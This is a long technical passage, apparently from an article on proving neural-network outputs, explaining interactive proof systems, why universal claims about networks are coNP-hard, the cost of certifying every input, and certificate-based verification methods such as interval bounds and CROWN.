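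For Sable, Solberg bounds the soundness error of the interactive protocol at 2⁻¹⁰³ per round, including the effect of a computational puzzle that increases the computation each attempt requires. Without interaction, a hash function generates the challenges, so a cheating prover can keep changing its messages until it gets favorable ones. With 2⁶⁰ attempts, its chance of success is at most about 2⁻⁴³ if the hash function behaves like a random one. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that removing interaction by hashing can break the soundness of a standard GKR-based argument. Designers have responded with measures such as preventing the prover from choosing the circuit and using hash functions too complex for the circuit to compute.

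A software error could make the verifier accept false statements even if the mathematics is right. Anthropic's team built FlashProve with help from its own AI model, Claude. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The faster verifier, written in C++, agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so people still have to compare them by hand.

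### What the statement leaves out

The commitment fixes W, but it doesn't show where W came from. For an open model, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights. For a closed model, a client learns only that the weights behind this reply are the ones the company committed to. That is still useful if an outside evaluator has tested a model with the same commitment, because the client then knows the tested model produced the reply.

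The client also has to know all of x. Many services add hidden instructions before the user's prompt, and Sable's verifier rejects a proof if it doesn't have them. FlashProve-Next can keep these instructions secret and commits the company to them in advance. If the model uses a search engine or another outside tool, Song's system doesn't check whether the tool's answer is true.

A proof that y = F(W, x, r) does not establish that y is true or safe. If the network recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, an honest prover can prove that reply as easily as a correct one. The proof shows that the committed model recommended that dose and that nobody altered the recommendation afterward.

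The proof also does not establish anything about any other x, even one that differs by a single word. Qwen2.5-32B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so there are more than 10^51 possible ten-token prompts.

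## Why can no doubly-efficient protocol cover universal claims in general?

A universal claim about a neural network can encode a logic puzzle of any size. If an ordinary computer could act as the honest prover for all such claims, it could also solve the puzzles quickly, which hardly anyone in the field believes is possible. A large number of possible inputs does not by itself make a universal claim hard to prove. For example, the one-line network max(0, 2x + 1) stays within its limit on infinitely many inputs, and one observation about its shape proves this.

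### Turning a formula into a network

The puzzles are *3-SAT* formulas. Each variable is either true or false, and each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or", as in (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃). An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. The question of whether a satisfying assignment exists is in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any other NP question into a 3-SAT formula. The corresponding coNP question is whether a formula is *unsatisfiable*.

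Write 1 for true, 0 for false and ReLU(z) for max(0, z), the operation that replaces a negative number with zero. Each clause becomes one ReLU. For the clause above, it is

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

The clause is false only if x₁ and x₃ are 0 and x₂ is 1, and then this unit outputs 1. If any part of the clause is true, the number in the brackets is zero or negative, so the unit outputs 0. The sum of these units' outputs is therefore the number of clauses that the assignment makes false.

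A network also accepts inputs like 0.5, which are neither true nor false. To deal with these, each variable adds a penalty:

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

This equals x up to 1/2 and 1 − x after that. On the interval from 0 to 1, it is zero only at the endpoints.

Let N(x) be the sum of all the clause units and penalties. None of these terms is negative when the inputs lie between 0 and 1. N(x) can therefore be zero only if every term is zero, which means that x consists of 0s and 1s and breaks no clause. So the universal claim

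N(x) > 0 for every x in [0,1]ⁿ

is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A counterexample to the claim is a satisfying assignment.

Here are some values for the formula (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃):

| Input | First clause | Second clause | Penalties | N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
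| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row satisfies both clauses, so the universal claim about this network is false.

Allowing for small errors doesn't make the problem easier. Suppose an input rounds to an assignment that breaks some clause, as (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) rounds to (0, 1, 0). Each part of that clause lowers the clause unit's output by no more than its variable's penalty adds, so the clause unit and the three penalties add up to at least 1. N(x) is therefore at least 1 everywhere for an unsatisfiable formula, while it reaches 0 for a satisfiable one. Finding the network's lowest output to within 0.4 would be enough to tell whether the formula is satisfiable.

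*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for networks only four units wide that run repeatedly on their own output. Approximating the worst output to within any error below 1/4 is NP-hard for a moderate number of repetitions, and no algorithm can do it if the number of repetitions is unlimited.

The network for a formula with n variables and m clauses needs only one layer of 2n + m ReLUs, because x equals ReLU(x) on this range. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, a computer can write down the 600-ReLU network almost immediately. Deciding universal claims about networks is therefore coNP-hard.

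### The original proof and its repair

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, published a reduction from 3-SAT with clause units like these. To keep each input close to 0 or 1, they picked a small number ε, computed

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. But the result is also 0 at x = 0.5, so 0.5 passes the test. If every variable is 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, which counts as true. The construction would therefore report that every 3-SAT formula is satisfiable.

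Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange corrected the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). The network N above is a rearrangement of one from their revised version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Their network outputs n/2 − N(x), and they ask whether this output can reach n/2.

Sälzer and Lange also filled a gap in the proof that the search for a bad input belongs to NP. A bad input is a list of real numbers, and Katz and colleagues had not shown that whenever one exists, some bad input has a short description. They use a different witness, a list of which ReLUs are active, meaning that they pass on their value instead of replacing it with zero. Given this list, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a matching bad input, or show that there is none, in polynomial time. So if a bad input exists, at least one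 can be written with polynomially many digits.

The hard networks don't need peculiar weights. Sälzer and Lange show that any one negative number, any one positive number and zero are enough. Nor does the hardness depend on claims about a limit on the output. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), it is coNP-complete to decide whether a single layer of ReLUs always gives different outputs for different inputs, even if each unit reads at most two inputs. (A problem is *coNP-complete* if it is coNP-hard and also lies in coNP.)

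### Whole-number networks and transformers

Systems like Sable prove runs of *quantised* networks, which use whole numbers of limited size. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete for these networks too, so deciding the universal claim that no bad input exists is coNP-complete. Their reduction uses only the weights 0, 1 and 1/2 (up to sign), which almost any number format can represent.

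*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that a version of the verification problem for quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. Alsmann and colleagues later explained that the extra hardness comes from how that version is defined rather than from rounding. It lets the property refer to individual bits of the numbers, and it treats the number of bits as part of the problem's input. For a network whose number format is already fixed, the problem is NP-complete even with such properties.

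Language models are *transformers*, networks built around attention. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it, and asked how hard it is to decide whether a given one accepts any text at all. The answer depends on the permitted length:

- If the texts have at most n symbols, and the running time may grow with n itself, the problem is NP-complete.
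- If the running time may grow only with the number of digits in n, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP.
- With no limit on length, the problem is undecidable for some kinds of transformer, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

A real language model reads a limited number of tokens, so the NP-complete case is the closest to practice.

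*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer whose attention picks out one position at a time. If texts can be any length, deciding whether such a transformer rejects all of them is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. A small transformer of this kind can check a counter that runs up to 2^(2^N), so the shortest text it accepts can have at least that many symbols. For N = 10, this number has 309 digits.

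This leads to a limit that doesn't rest on any unproved assumption. Interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier cover exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those solvable with polynomial memory, and some problems solvable with exponential memory are provably outside PSPACE. So no such proof system covers all these claims about texts of unlimited length, however powerful the prover is. For texts of limited length, the only obstacle is the honest prover's running time.

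### Running both sides on one computer

Goldreich gives a short proof that doubly-efficient protocols can't go beyond BPP. Suppose that someone had such a protocol for all universal claims about networks. Anybody could then use it to decide whether a formula is unsatisfiable:

1. Turn the formula into the network N.
2. Run the honest prover's program and the verifier's program on one computer, and pass the messages between them, with "N(x) > 0 for every x in [0,1]ⁿ" as the statement.
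3. Do this 20 times with fresh coin tosses, and answer "unsatisfiable" only if the verifier accepts every time.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the statement is true, so by completeness the verifier accepts every time. If the formula is satisfiable, the statement is false. Soundness covers every possible prover, including the honest prover's program when it runs on a false statement, so the verifier accepts each time with probability at most 1/2. The chance of a wrong answer after 20 runs is below one in a million. (On a false statement, the prover's program might run past its usual time limit. In that case the computer stops it and counts the run as a rejection.)

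The prover and verifier both run in polynomial time, so running them together does too. This procedure would put unsatisfiability, and therefore all of coNP, in BPP. It could also be used to find satisfying assignments. For a satisfiable formula with 100 variables, one could set x₁ to true, test whether the formula is still satisfiable, change x₁ to false if it isn't, and continue with x₂. About a hundred tests would produce a satisfying assignment, which anyone could then check. The protocol would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

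This rules the protocol out only if no such algorithm exists, as nearly everyone expects. If P equaled NP, coNP would also equal P, and an ordinary algorithm could decide these universal claims in polynomial time. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project that set many AI agents to work on the P versus NP question in November 2026. The question was still open as of 25 November.

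Goldreich's theorem also limits how much memory the question can require. If the verifier runs in nearly linear time, a machine can answer the question without a prover by going through all the possible conversations one at a time, which takes nearly linear memory. This condition doesn't exclude the claims about N, since a search through all the assignments also needs little memory.

The BPP limit applies only to the strict definition of doubly-efficient, not to provers that may take exponential time.

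### Why cryptography doesn't help

Goldreich points out that doubly-efficient arguments are confined to BPP for the same reason as proofs, even though they give a weaker guarantee. The only prover that the procedure above runs is the honest one, which takes polynomial time. An argument's soundness covers provers with bounded power, including this one when the statement is false.

Commitments, hash functions and secret keys don't change this, because one computer can run both parties and any efficient setup. Adding provers doesn't help either, since the computer can run them all. Assuming collision-resistant hash functions exist, Kilian's approach covers every question in BPP, which is the most any doubly-efficient argument can cover.

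### One network is not a family

The reduction involves infinitely many formulas and networks, so its conclusion applies only to methods that must work for all of them. If a claim about one fixed network and one fixed property is true, a program that always prints "true" answers it correctly, although somebody still has to establish that the answer is right. Under the usual assumptions, the theorem rules out a general and efficient way to prove such claims, but there may still be a short proof that one particular language model never produces a certain sentence.

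Putting a fixed limit on the number of ReLUs also avoids the theorem, but helps little in practice. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem then takes only polynomial time, because one can try every set of active units and solve a linear program for each. With 600 ReLUs, there are 2^600 sets, or about 10^180, and the method counts as polynomial only because this number doesn't grow with the rest of the problem.

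Universal claims are easier to check for networks with few inputs and few layers. The inputs of a ReLU network fall into regions where the network is linear, and a program can check these regions one by one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the running time as about n^((ℓ−1)d), where d is the number of inputs, ℓ the number of layers and n the number of units in a hidden layer. This is polynomial when d and ℓ are fixed, so the limit on doubly-efficient proofs doesn't rule out proving universal claims about such networks.

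The exponent still grows quickly. With five inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the formula gives 10^30. Froese and colleagues show that no method can do much better in general if 3-SAT takes exponential time, as most theorists suspect. Limiting only the number of inputs isn't enough, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited.

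### Whether trained networks are hard

The reduction produces networks that nobody would train, so a method that is slow on them can still be fast on networks that people use. Katz and colleagues tested their program on networks of 300 ReLUs each that steer aircraft away from one another. Checking every combination of active and inactive units would mean about 10^90 cases. The program never had to try both states for most of the units, and it skipped large parts of the search.

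The proof time still varied greatly with the set of inputs. For one test point, the program took 6 seconds to prove that the network's advice stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.01. With changes of up to 0.1, the proof took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours. Katz and colleagues could prove robustness over all inputs at once only for small networks.

Adding random noise to a network's weights does not, in general, make exact verification easy. Noise does help the simplex method for linear programming, which can be very slow on specially constructed problems but is fast on average once someone adds noise to them. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies a model in which an adversary picks the network and every weight then receives random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. It shows that, unless NP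 lies in BPP, no verifier that always answers correctly has a polynomial expected running time for every such network.

The network N above wouldn't be enough to prove this, because its output separates the two kinds of formula by only 1, and the total effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian starts from a stronger fact, that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. In the network for such a formula with 600 clauses, the highest output is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 otherwise. With the threshold at 190, the noise would have to shift the output by at least 10 to change the answer. On average it shifts the output by less than 5.4 even at the worst input, and the chance that it changes the answer is at most about 3 in 10^33.

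The adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, so Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard. A user of analog chips might want a related proof that a property holds for every setting of the weights within some tolerance. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that this problem is even harder, placing it outside the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with NP and coNP.

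Claims about a capable language model can encode hard problems even if its weights weren't specially constructed. Suppose a set of prompts gives the model the same formula with every possible assignment and asks whether each assignment satisfies it. If the model always answers correctly, the claim that it never answers "yes" to these prompts is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The formula has to fit into the model's input, which limits its length, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. But a method that could prove every true claim of this kind would have to prove unsatisfiability for every unsatisfiable formula up to that length.

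### Why a bad input is easier to prove

The computer that runs both sides is given only the network and the property. If the honest prover has extra information, the computer can't simulate it, and the limit no longer applies. Goldreich lists such provers, which are common in cryptography, as one accepted kind of efficient prover.

A prover that already has a bad input can easily prove that one exists, because the input is a short witness. The prover sends it, and the verifier runs the network on it. If the network is too large for the verifier to run, the prover can add a proof of that single run. Without the bad input, the prover would first have to find one, and an efficient prover that always succeeded would again put NP in BPP.

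Some networks have short certificates for universal claims. But if every true universal claim about a network had a short certificate that a verifier could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists think is false.

Interaction can save the verifier time, but an efficient prover still needs a short proof of the claim. Suppose that for every true claim, some short piece of information would let an efficient prover convince the verifier. The prover could send that information instead, and anyone could use it to run both sides of the conversation in polynomial time. No such information would help with a false claim, because soundness holds whatever information the prover has. The information would therefore be a written proof that the reader checks with the help of coin tosses. Theorists doubt that all true coNP statements have such proofs.

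Prompt search shows the same asymmetry. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) studies the problem of deciding, given a transformer and a list of examples with their correct answers, whether some prompt of limited length brings the model's error down to a stated level. This problem is NP-complete, yet optimisation programs often find good prompts in practice. Running the model on each example proves that such a prompt works, but a failed search does not prove that none exists.

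## What would an honest prover have to pay to certify every input?

GKR can prove a claim about every input to a network, as long as the set of inputs is finite, and the verifier's work stays manageable. The prover runs the network on every input, counts the violations and proves that the count is zero. If the inputs have n bits, the prover does about 2^n times as much work as it would to prove a single run.

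### A circuit that tries every input

Suppose a circuit of size S and depth D runs the network on one n-bit input and outputs 1 if that input violates the claim and 0 otherwise. The prover and verifier agree on a larger circuit that contains 2^n copies of this one, one for each possible input. A binary tree of additions then sums the 2^n outputs. The whole circuit has about 2^n · S gates but only about D + n layers.

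Suppose the claim is that the network max(0, 2x + 1) outputs at most 2 when x is 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so two bits are enough to label the input. The four copies of the network compute 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Only the last output exceeds 2, so the tests give 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their total is 1, and the counterexample is x = 0.75. If the limit were 3, every output would pass and the total would be 0.

In the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier's time depends on the circuit's depth and on the logarithm of its size. The logarithm of 2^n · S is n + log S, so the verifier's time is polynomial in n, D and the length of the network's description. The verifier also needs the input layer's extension and the wiring predicates, each at a random point. Both would be out of reach for an arbitrary circuit of this size, but here they follow simple rules:

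- The input layer lists all 2^n inputs, which is far too much to read. But bit i of an input is just bit i of that input's label, so the extension at any point is a sum of n short terms.
- As in Thaler's 2013 method, the copies are identical and don't interact below the tree. The verifier computes the wiring predicate for a single copy and multiplies it by n factors that test whether the copy labels match.

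In a network with 100 layers of a million gates each, the sum-checks for one input take 4,000 rounds. For all 2^100 inputs, a gate's label has 120 bits instead of 20, so the sum-checks take 24,000 rounds. The tree of additions adds about 10,000 more, or 100 if a single sum-check over the 100 input bits replaces it. The verifier therefore goes through six to nine times as many rounds as for one input. The prover, however, has to compute about 10^38 gates instead of 10^8, which would take 4 trillion years at a billion billion gates per second.

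The prover's tables have at most S entries if the sum-check variables label only the gates of one run, but they need a separate entry for each of the 2^n inputs if the variables also label the inputs.

The copies don't depend on each other, so the search fits into a shallow circuit. It doesn't need the June 2026 protocol of Chen and colleagues, which is for long computations that may have no shallow circuit.

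### When violations add up to zero

GKR proves the total number of violations only as an element of the field, so 97 violations would count as zero modulo 97. Since there can be as many as 2^n violations, the field's *characteristic*, the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0, has to be greater than 2^n.

The field's characteristic must be greater than 2^n, not just its number of elements. For every prime p, there is a field with p⁴ elements and characteristic p. If p is about 2.1 billion, the size of the small field that Sable uses, the larger field has about 2^124 elements, but p violations still add up to zero.

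*Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) uses the integers modulo a prime between 2^n and 2^(n+1). Such a prime always exists, and the prover can send one with a short proof that it is prime. But arithmetic with n-bit numbers is slow when n is large.

Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, suggest that the prover state the exact count before the field is chosen at random. Suppose the prover claims there are no violations, but there are really N, with N at most 2^100. The false claim goes undetected only if the chosen prime divides N. At most one 61-bit prime can divide N, because the product of two would be larger than 2^100, and there are more than 10^16 such primes to choose from.

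A verifier can check whether there are any violations without counting them. It treats the 2^n test results as the circuit's outputs, and the prover has to show that their extension is zero at a random point. If every result is 0, the extension is zero everywhere. If any result is 1, the extension is a nonzero polynomial of total degree at most n, so it is zero at a random point with probability at most n/|F|. In the example with the limit at 2, the extension is x₁x₂. The check works in any large field, whatever its characteristic, but the prover still has to run the network on every input.

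### The price for a language model

Sable takes 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents to prove one run of Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens. A prompt that is fixed except for 20 places, each of which can hold either of two words, has 2^20 versions, or about a million. Proving each run separately would take one GPU about three years.

| Free part of the prompt | Number of prompts | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
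| One token | 152,064 | 163 days | $9,700 |
| 20 bits | 1.05 million | 3.1 years | $67,000 |
| 30 bits | 1.07 billion | 3,100 years | $69 million |
| Two tokens | 23 billion | 68,000 years | $1.5 billion |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 3.2 million years | $70 billion |

These figures assume a fixed sampling seed. A claim about every reply the model might give must also cover every possible seed.

Separate proofs also give the verifier a lot of data to check. For 20 free bits, the proofs take up 135 tebibytes (about 148 million megabytes), and checking them at 19 seconds each would take one processor core 231 days. A single proof for the large circuit would eliminate nearly all of this data and checking time, but the prover would still have to run the model on every prompt.

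Running the model without proofs is 41 to 50 times faster, so one GPU could try all one million prompts in three to four weeks. An auditor who has the weights and a GPU might as well test the prompts directly.

If all 4,096 tokens can vary, there are more than 10^21,200 possible prompts. If the prover certified them one at a time, hardware a trillion times faster would reduce the exponent in the total running time by only 12.

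### One message instead of many rounds

No protocol can make the honest prover and the verifier together faster than the best algorithm for deciding the claim, because running both on one computer also decides it. According to the *strong exponential time hypothesis*, deciding whether a formula with n variables has a solution takes nearly 2^n steps in the worst case if its clauses can be long enough. If this also holds for randomized algorithms, a prover that works for every formula needs nearly 2^n steps whenever the verifier is much faster than that.

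Williams instead reduced the number of messages. In the resulting *Merlin–Arthur proof*, the prover sends a single message and the verifier then checks it using random coin tosses. The proof relies on a quick way to check many evaluations of the same circuit.

Suppose the circuit multiplies two numbers, and the verifier wants the products for the pairs (2, 1), (3, 5) and (4, 9). If the pairs are numbered 0, 1 and 2, then pair number t consists of 2 + t and 1 + 4t. The prover sends one polynomial for all the products:

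Q(t) = 4t² + 9t + 2

The verifier tests Q at a random t, again modulo 97. If t is 10, the circuit gives 12 · 41 = 492 and Q gives 400 + 90 + 2 = 492. A wrong polynomial of degree 2 would pass at no more than two of the 97 values of t. The verifier then computes Q(0), Q(1) and Q(2) to get the products 2, 15 and 36, so it has used the circuit once instead of three times.

With K inputs and a circuit of degree d, the polynomial Q has degree at most d · K. The verifier's work is roughly K times the larger of d and n, plus one run of the circuit. Running the circuit on every input would take K runs.

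To add up the results for all 2^n inputs, Williams splits the n bits into two halves. A larger circuit takes the first half as input and sums the results over every setting of the second half. The verifier needs this circuit's output at 2^(n/2) points, and it can get them all from one polynomial. For 20 bits, there are 1,024 points, each covering 1,024 inputs. The verifier runs the larger circuit once, which takes as much work as 1,024 runs of the original circuit instead of about a million. For 100 bits, the work would equal 2^50 runs of the original circuit, or about 10^15.

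To find Q, the prover needs the larger circuit's output at about d · 2^(n/2) points, and computing each output takes 2^(n/2) runs of the original circuit. The total is about d · 2^n runs, which is d times as many as trying every input once.

The degree d can also double with each layer of multiplications, so for deep circuits even the verifier may save no time. Williams's theorem for logical circuits requires the depth to grow more slowly than n. GKR avoids this problem because it goes through the circuit one layer at a time instead of writing it as a single polynomial.

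Williams also shows that more rounds make the verifier faster. With c rounds, the verifier's time falls to about 2^(n/(c+1)), while the prover's work still grows as 2^n. For 100 variables, the verifier's time is about 2^20 with four rounds and 2^10 with nine.

The one-message proof disproved a conjecture by Carmosino and colleagues. They had proposed that, in any proof with a fixed number of rounds, a verifier needs roughly 2^n time to confirm that a formula has no solution.

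### Does the prover have to count?

To prove a universal claim, a prover only has to show that there are zero violations, which might be easier than proving an arbitrary count. Williams asked whether a proof that a formula has no solutions could be much shorter than a proof of how many solutions it has.

The sum-check prover can't simply send zeros when a formula has no solutions. For example, the formula "x and not x" becomes the polynomial x(1 − x), which is zero at both 0 and 1, so the total is zero. But the prover's message has to be t − t², which isn't zero elsewhere. If the verifier draws 5, the next claim is −20, which matches the value the verifier computes from the polynomial itself. If the prover had sent zeros, the claim would be 0 and the check would fail. With more variables, the prover has to add up such values over all settings of the remaining variables, and the known ways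 of doing this in general are as hard as counting solutions.

According to *From Proof Complexity to Circuit Complexity via Interactive Protocols* (2024), if small circuits could solve these counting problems, the prover could send the verifier a circuit that computes the prover's sum-check messages. The verifier could then run both sides of the protocol itself, so every true coNP statement would have a short Merlin–Arthur proof.

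A weaker prover might be enough, one that can't count solutions but can find out instantly whether any formula has one. Such a prover is said to have an *NP oracle*. If a formula is satisfiable, the prover can find a solution by fixing one variable at a time. It can also tell that a formula is unsatisfiable, but nobody knows whether it could convince a verifier of this.

*Is Satisfiability Checkable?* (2004), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, connects this question to *program checking*, which Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced. A checker can run a program on any inputs, and must either confirm the program's answer on the original input or report that the program makes a mistake somewhere. Satisfiability has a checker if and only if an NP oracle can answer the questions in some interactive proof of unsatisfiability. The prover's answers can even be fixed in advance, which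 makes cheating harder. All proofs known in 2004 seemed to need a prover that could count solutions, or at least count them modulo some number.

The question still appears to be open. AI systems have recently solved several old problems in complexity theory, but OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers fields such as arithmetic circuit complexity and quantum complexity, not the power of provers.

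A prover that needed only yes-or-no answers about whether a formula has a solution could be useful in practice, because programs that search for one solution are often fast even on large formulas. It would still be slow on the hardest formulas, since a prover that ran in polynomial time on all of them would put NP in BPP.

### Provers that follow a solver

A *solver*, a program that decides whether formulas have solutions, rarely tries all 2^n assignments. Couillard and colleagues argue that interactive proofs had found no use in solvers because the provers in those proofs tried every assignment. A solver might settle a formula in a second, and the prover would then need years to prove the answer.

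Their own prover uses the solver's data structure, a *binary decision diagram*, which is a network of yes/no tests on the variables in a fixed order. Paths merge if their remaining tests would be the same. For example, a table that shows whether the number of 1s among 100 bits is odd has 2^100 rows. The diagram needs only 199 tests, because the result depends only on the remaining bits and whether the count so far is odd.

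The prover can also use the diagram to compute a multilinear extension. Suppose a test on x leads to a part with value u if x is 0, and to a part with value v if x is 1. The value at the test is then

(1 − x)u + xv

and the formula also works when x isn't 0 or 1. For two bits, take the point (2, 4). The two tests on the second bit have the values 4 and 1 − 4 = −3, so the first test has the value (1 − 2) · 4 + 2 · (−3) = −10. The extension, x + y − 2xy, has the same value there. For 100 bits, the prover makes 199 such calculations instead of filling a table with 2^100 entries.

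The diagram also gives the number of solutions. When every variable is 1/2, the extension equals the function's average over all 0/1 inputs, so multiplying it by 2^n gives the count. In the earlier example with one violation, x₁x₂ is 1/4 there, and multiplying by 2² gives 1.

The protocol works back from the formula's output to its variables, much as GKR does. Joining two parts with "and" multiplies their polynomials, which can produce squares such as x², and a diagram can't represent these. The protocol therefore replaces x² with x, one variable at a time, and the verifier checks each replacement at a random point. Couillard and colleagues found that the polynomials between these replacements match the intermediate steps of the standard algorithm for combining two diagrams, so the prover gets them as a by-product of solving the formula.

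If the solver takes time T, the prover takes at most about n · T, and the version that Couillard and colleagues built takes only a constant multiple of T. The verifier's time is about n² times the length of the formula, no matter how large the diagrams get.

The system solved 96 of 172 unsatisfiable formulas containing "for all" and "there exists", with a limit of ten minutes each. The best of three other solvers solved 98. Producing the proofs multiplied the running time by about 2.8. For the largest formulas in a separate test, based on a domino game, solving and proving took 25 seconds and verification took one second. Another solver based on decision diagrams took 80 minutes, and checking its certificate took 91 minutes. Part of this gap is due to the other solver and its checker being written in Python, a slow language.

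*Model checkers* are programs that test whether a system, such as a circuit design, can ever reach a bad state. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) extends the method to these programs. Its prover takes 1 to 2.8 times as long as its solver, and its verifier took at most 3.6 seconds. The solver was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that gives no such proof.

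Modern solvers for ordinary logical formulas rely on *resolution* for many of their proofs and don't use decision diagrams. Resolution combines "x or A" and "not x or B" into "A or B". A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when repeated resolution leads to an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. These proofs can reach hundreds of terabytes in extreme cases, so it would help if the verifier didn't have to read them.

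Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024), in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, built a prover for the Davis–Putnam procedure, a method from 1960 that uses resolution to remove one variable at a time. The usual translation into polynomials doesn't work here, because the verifier can't tell which clauses contain x and which contain "not x". They translate x as 1 − x and "not x" as x³, with "or" as multiplication and "and" as addition, so that a polynomial is zero when its formula is true. The two clauses above then become

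(1 − x)A + x³B = Bx³ − Ax + A

The coefficients of x³ and x now separate the two kinds of clause. The verifier can use them to calculate AB, the translation of "A or B".

With a limit of 20 minutes, their prover could handle some formulas with more than 50 variables. They estimate that trying every assignment, even at ten million per second, would handle only about 33 variables in the same time. The verifier never took more than 0.2 milliseconds. But Davis–Putnam is an old method, and Kissat, a modern solver, was about five orders of magnitude faster than their prover.

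The protocol in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) can start from any resolution proof, including those that modern solvers produce. The verifier's time is roughly proportional to the length of the formula. In tests on formulas with up to 250 variables, the provers took about 150 times as long as the solver PicoSAT. Trying every assignment of 250 variables would take about 10^75 steps.

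This protocol needs either two provers that can't communicate or one prover whose answers don't depend on earlier questions. The verifier can't check either condition, so Czerner and colleagues recommend the protocol for catching mistakes, not for protection against a malicious prover.

It also doesn't show that an NP oracle is enough. Its provers don't count solutions, but they need a complete resolution proof, and for some families of formulas the shortest such proof grows exponentially with the size of the formula. One such family states that every pigeon can have its own hole when there are more pigeons than holes.

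None of these solver-based systems comes with measurements on neural networks, which lead to much larger formulas. For a network with 600 ReLUs and 8-bit values, a formula with one variable per bit needs 4,800 variables for the ReLU outputs alone.

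## When can a universal claim be proved cheaply?

A universal claim can be cheap to prove once somebody has found a short reason why it holds. A *certificate* turns that reason into data, so that a checking program can confirm the claim without trying every input. If W stands for the network's weights, φ for the property and π for the certificate, the prover finds π by any method it likes and then proves the single-run claim

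Check(W, φ, π) = accept

The checker is an ordinary program that runs once, so GKR or an argument like Sable's can certify its run. To conclude that the property holds for every input in the set, one also needs a theorem that the checker accepts only when this is true. One proof of this theorem covers every network the checker can read.

The limit on doubly-efficient proofs still stands, because finding π can take exponential time.

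A client who has the weights and a short certificate can run the checker directly. An interactive proof helps if the certificate is very long or if the owner wants to keep the weights secret. If the owner uses the same commitment for this proof and for proofs of individual answers, the client also learns that those answers came from the network with the property.

### Three bounds for one small network

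Take a network whose two inputs lie between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

It computes the distance between its inputs, so y is never more than 1. A verification program has to derive this from the weights.

The simplest method computes *interval bounds*, the lowest and highest values that each unit could have. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y ≤ 1. The two units can never both be positive, but the method misses this because it bounds each unit separately.

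*Splitting* the inputs into two cases recovers the bound y ≤ 1. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The certificate consists of the split and a short argument for each case.

For this network, straight lines give the same bound without a split. Between z = −1 and z = 1, the line (z + 1)/2 never falls below ReLU(z). It is enough to check the two ends, where the line and the ReLU are equal, because the graph of a ReLU never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Replacing both ReLUs with their lines gives

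y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

CROWN finds an upper and a lower line for every unit and combines them layer by layer, as Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified but Private*.

Lines aren't enough for the network N, which encodes a logical formula. When every input is 1/2, the lines give a lower bound of only 0 for each penalty and 0 or less for each clause unit. The method therefore can't prove that N(x) > 0, even if the formula is unsatisfiable, and the verifier has to split.

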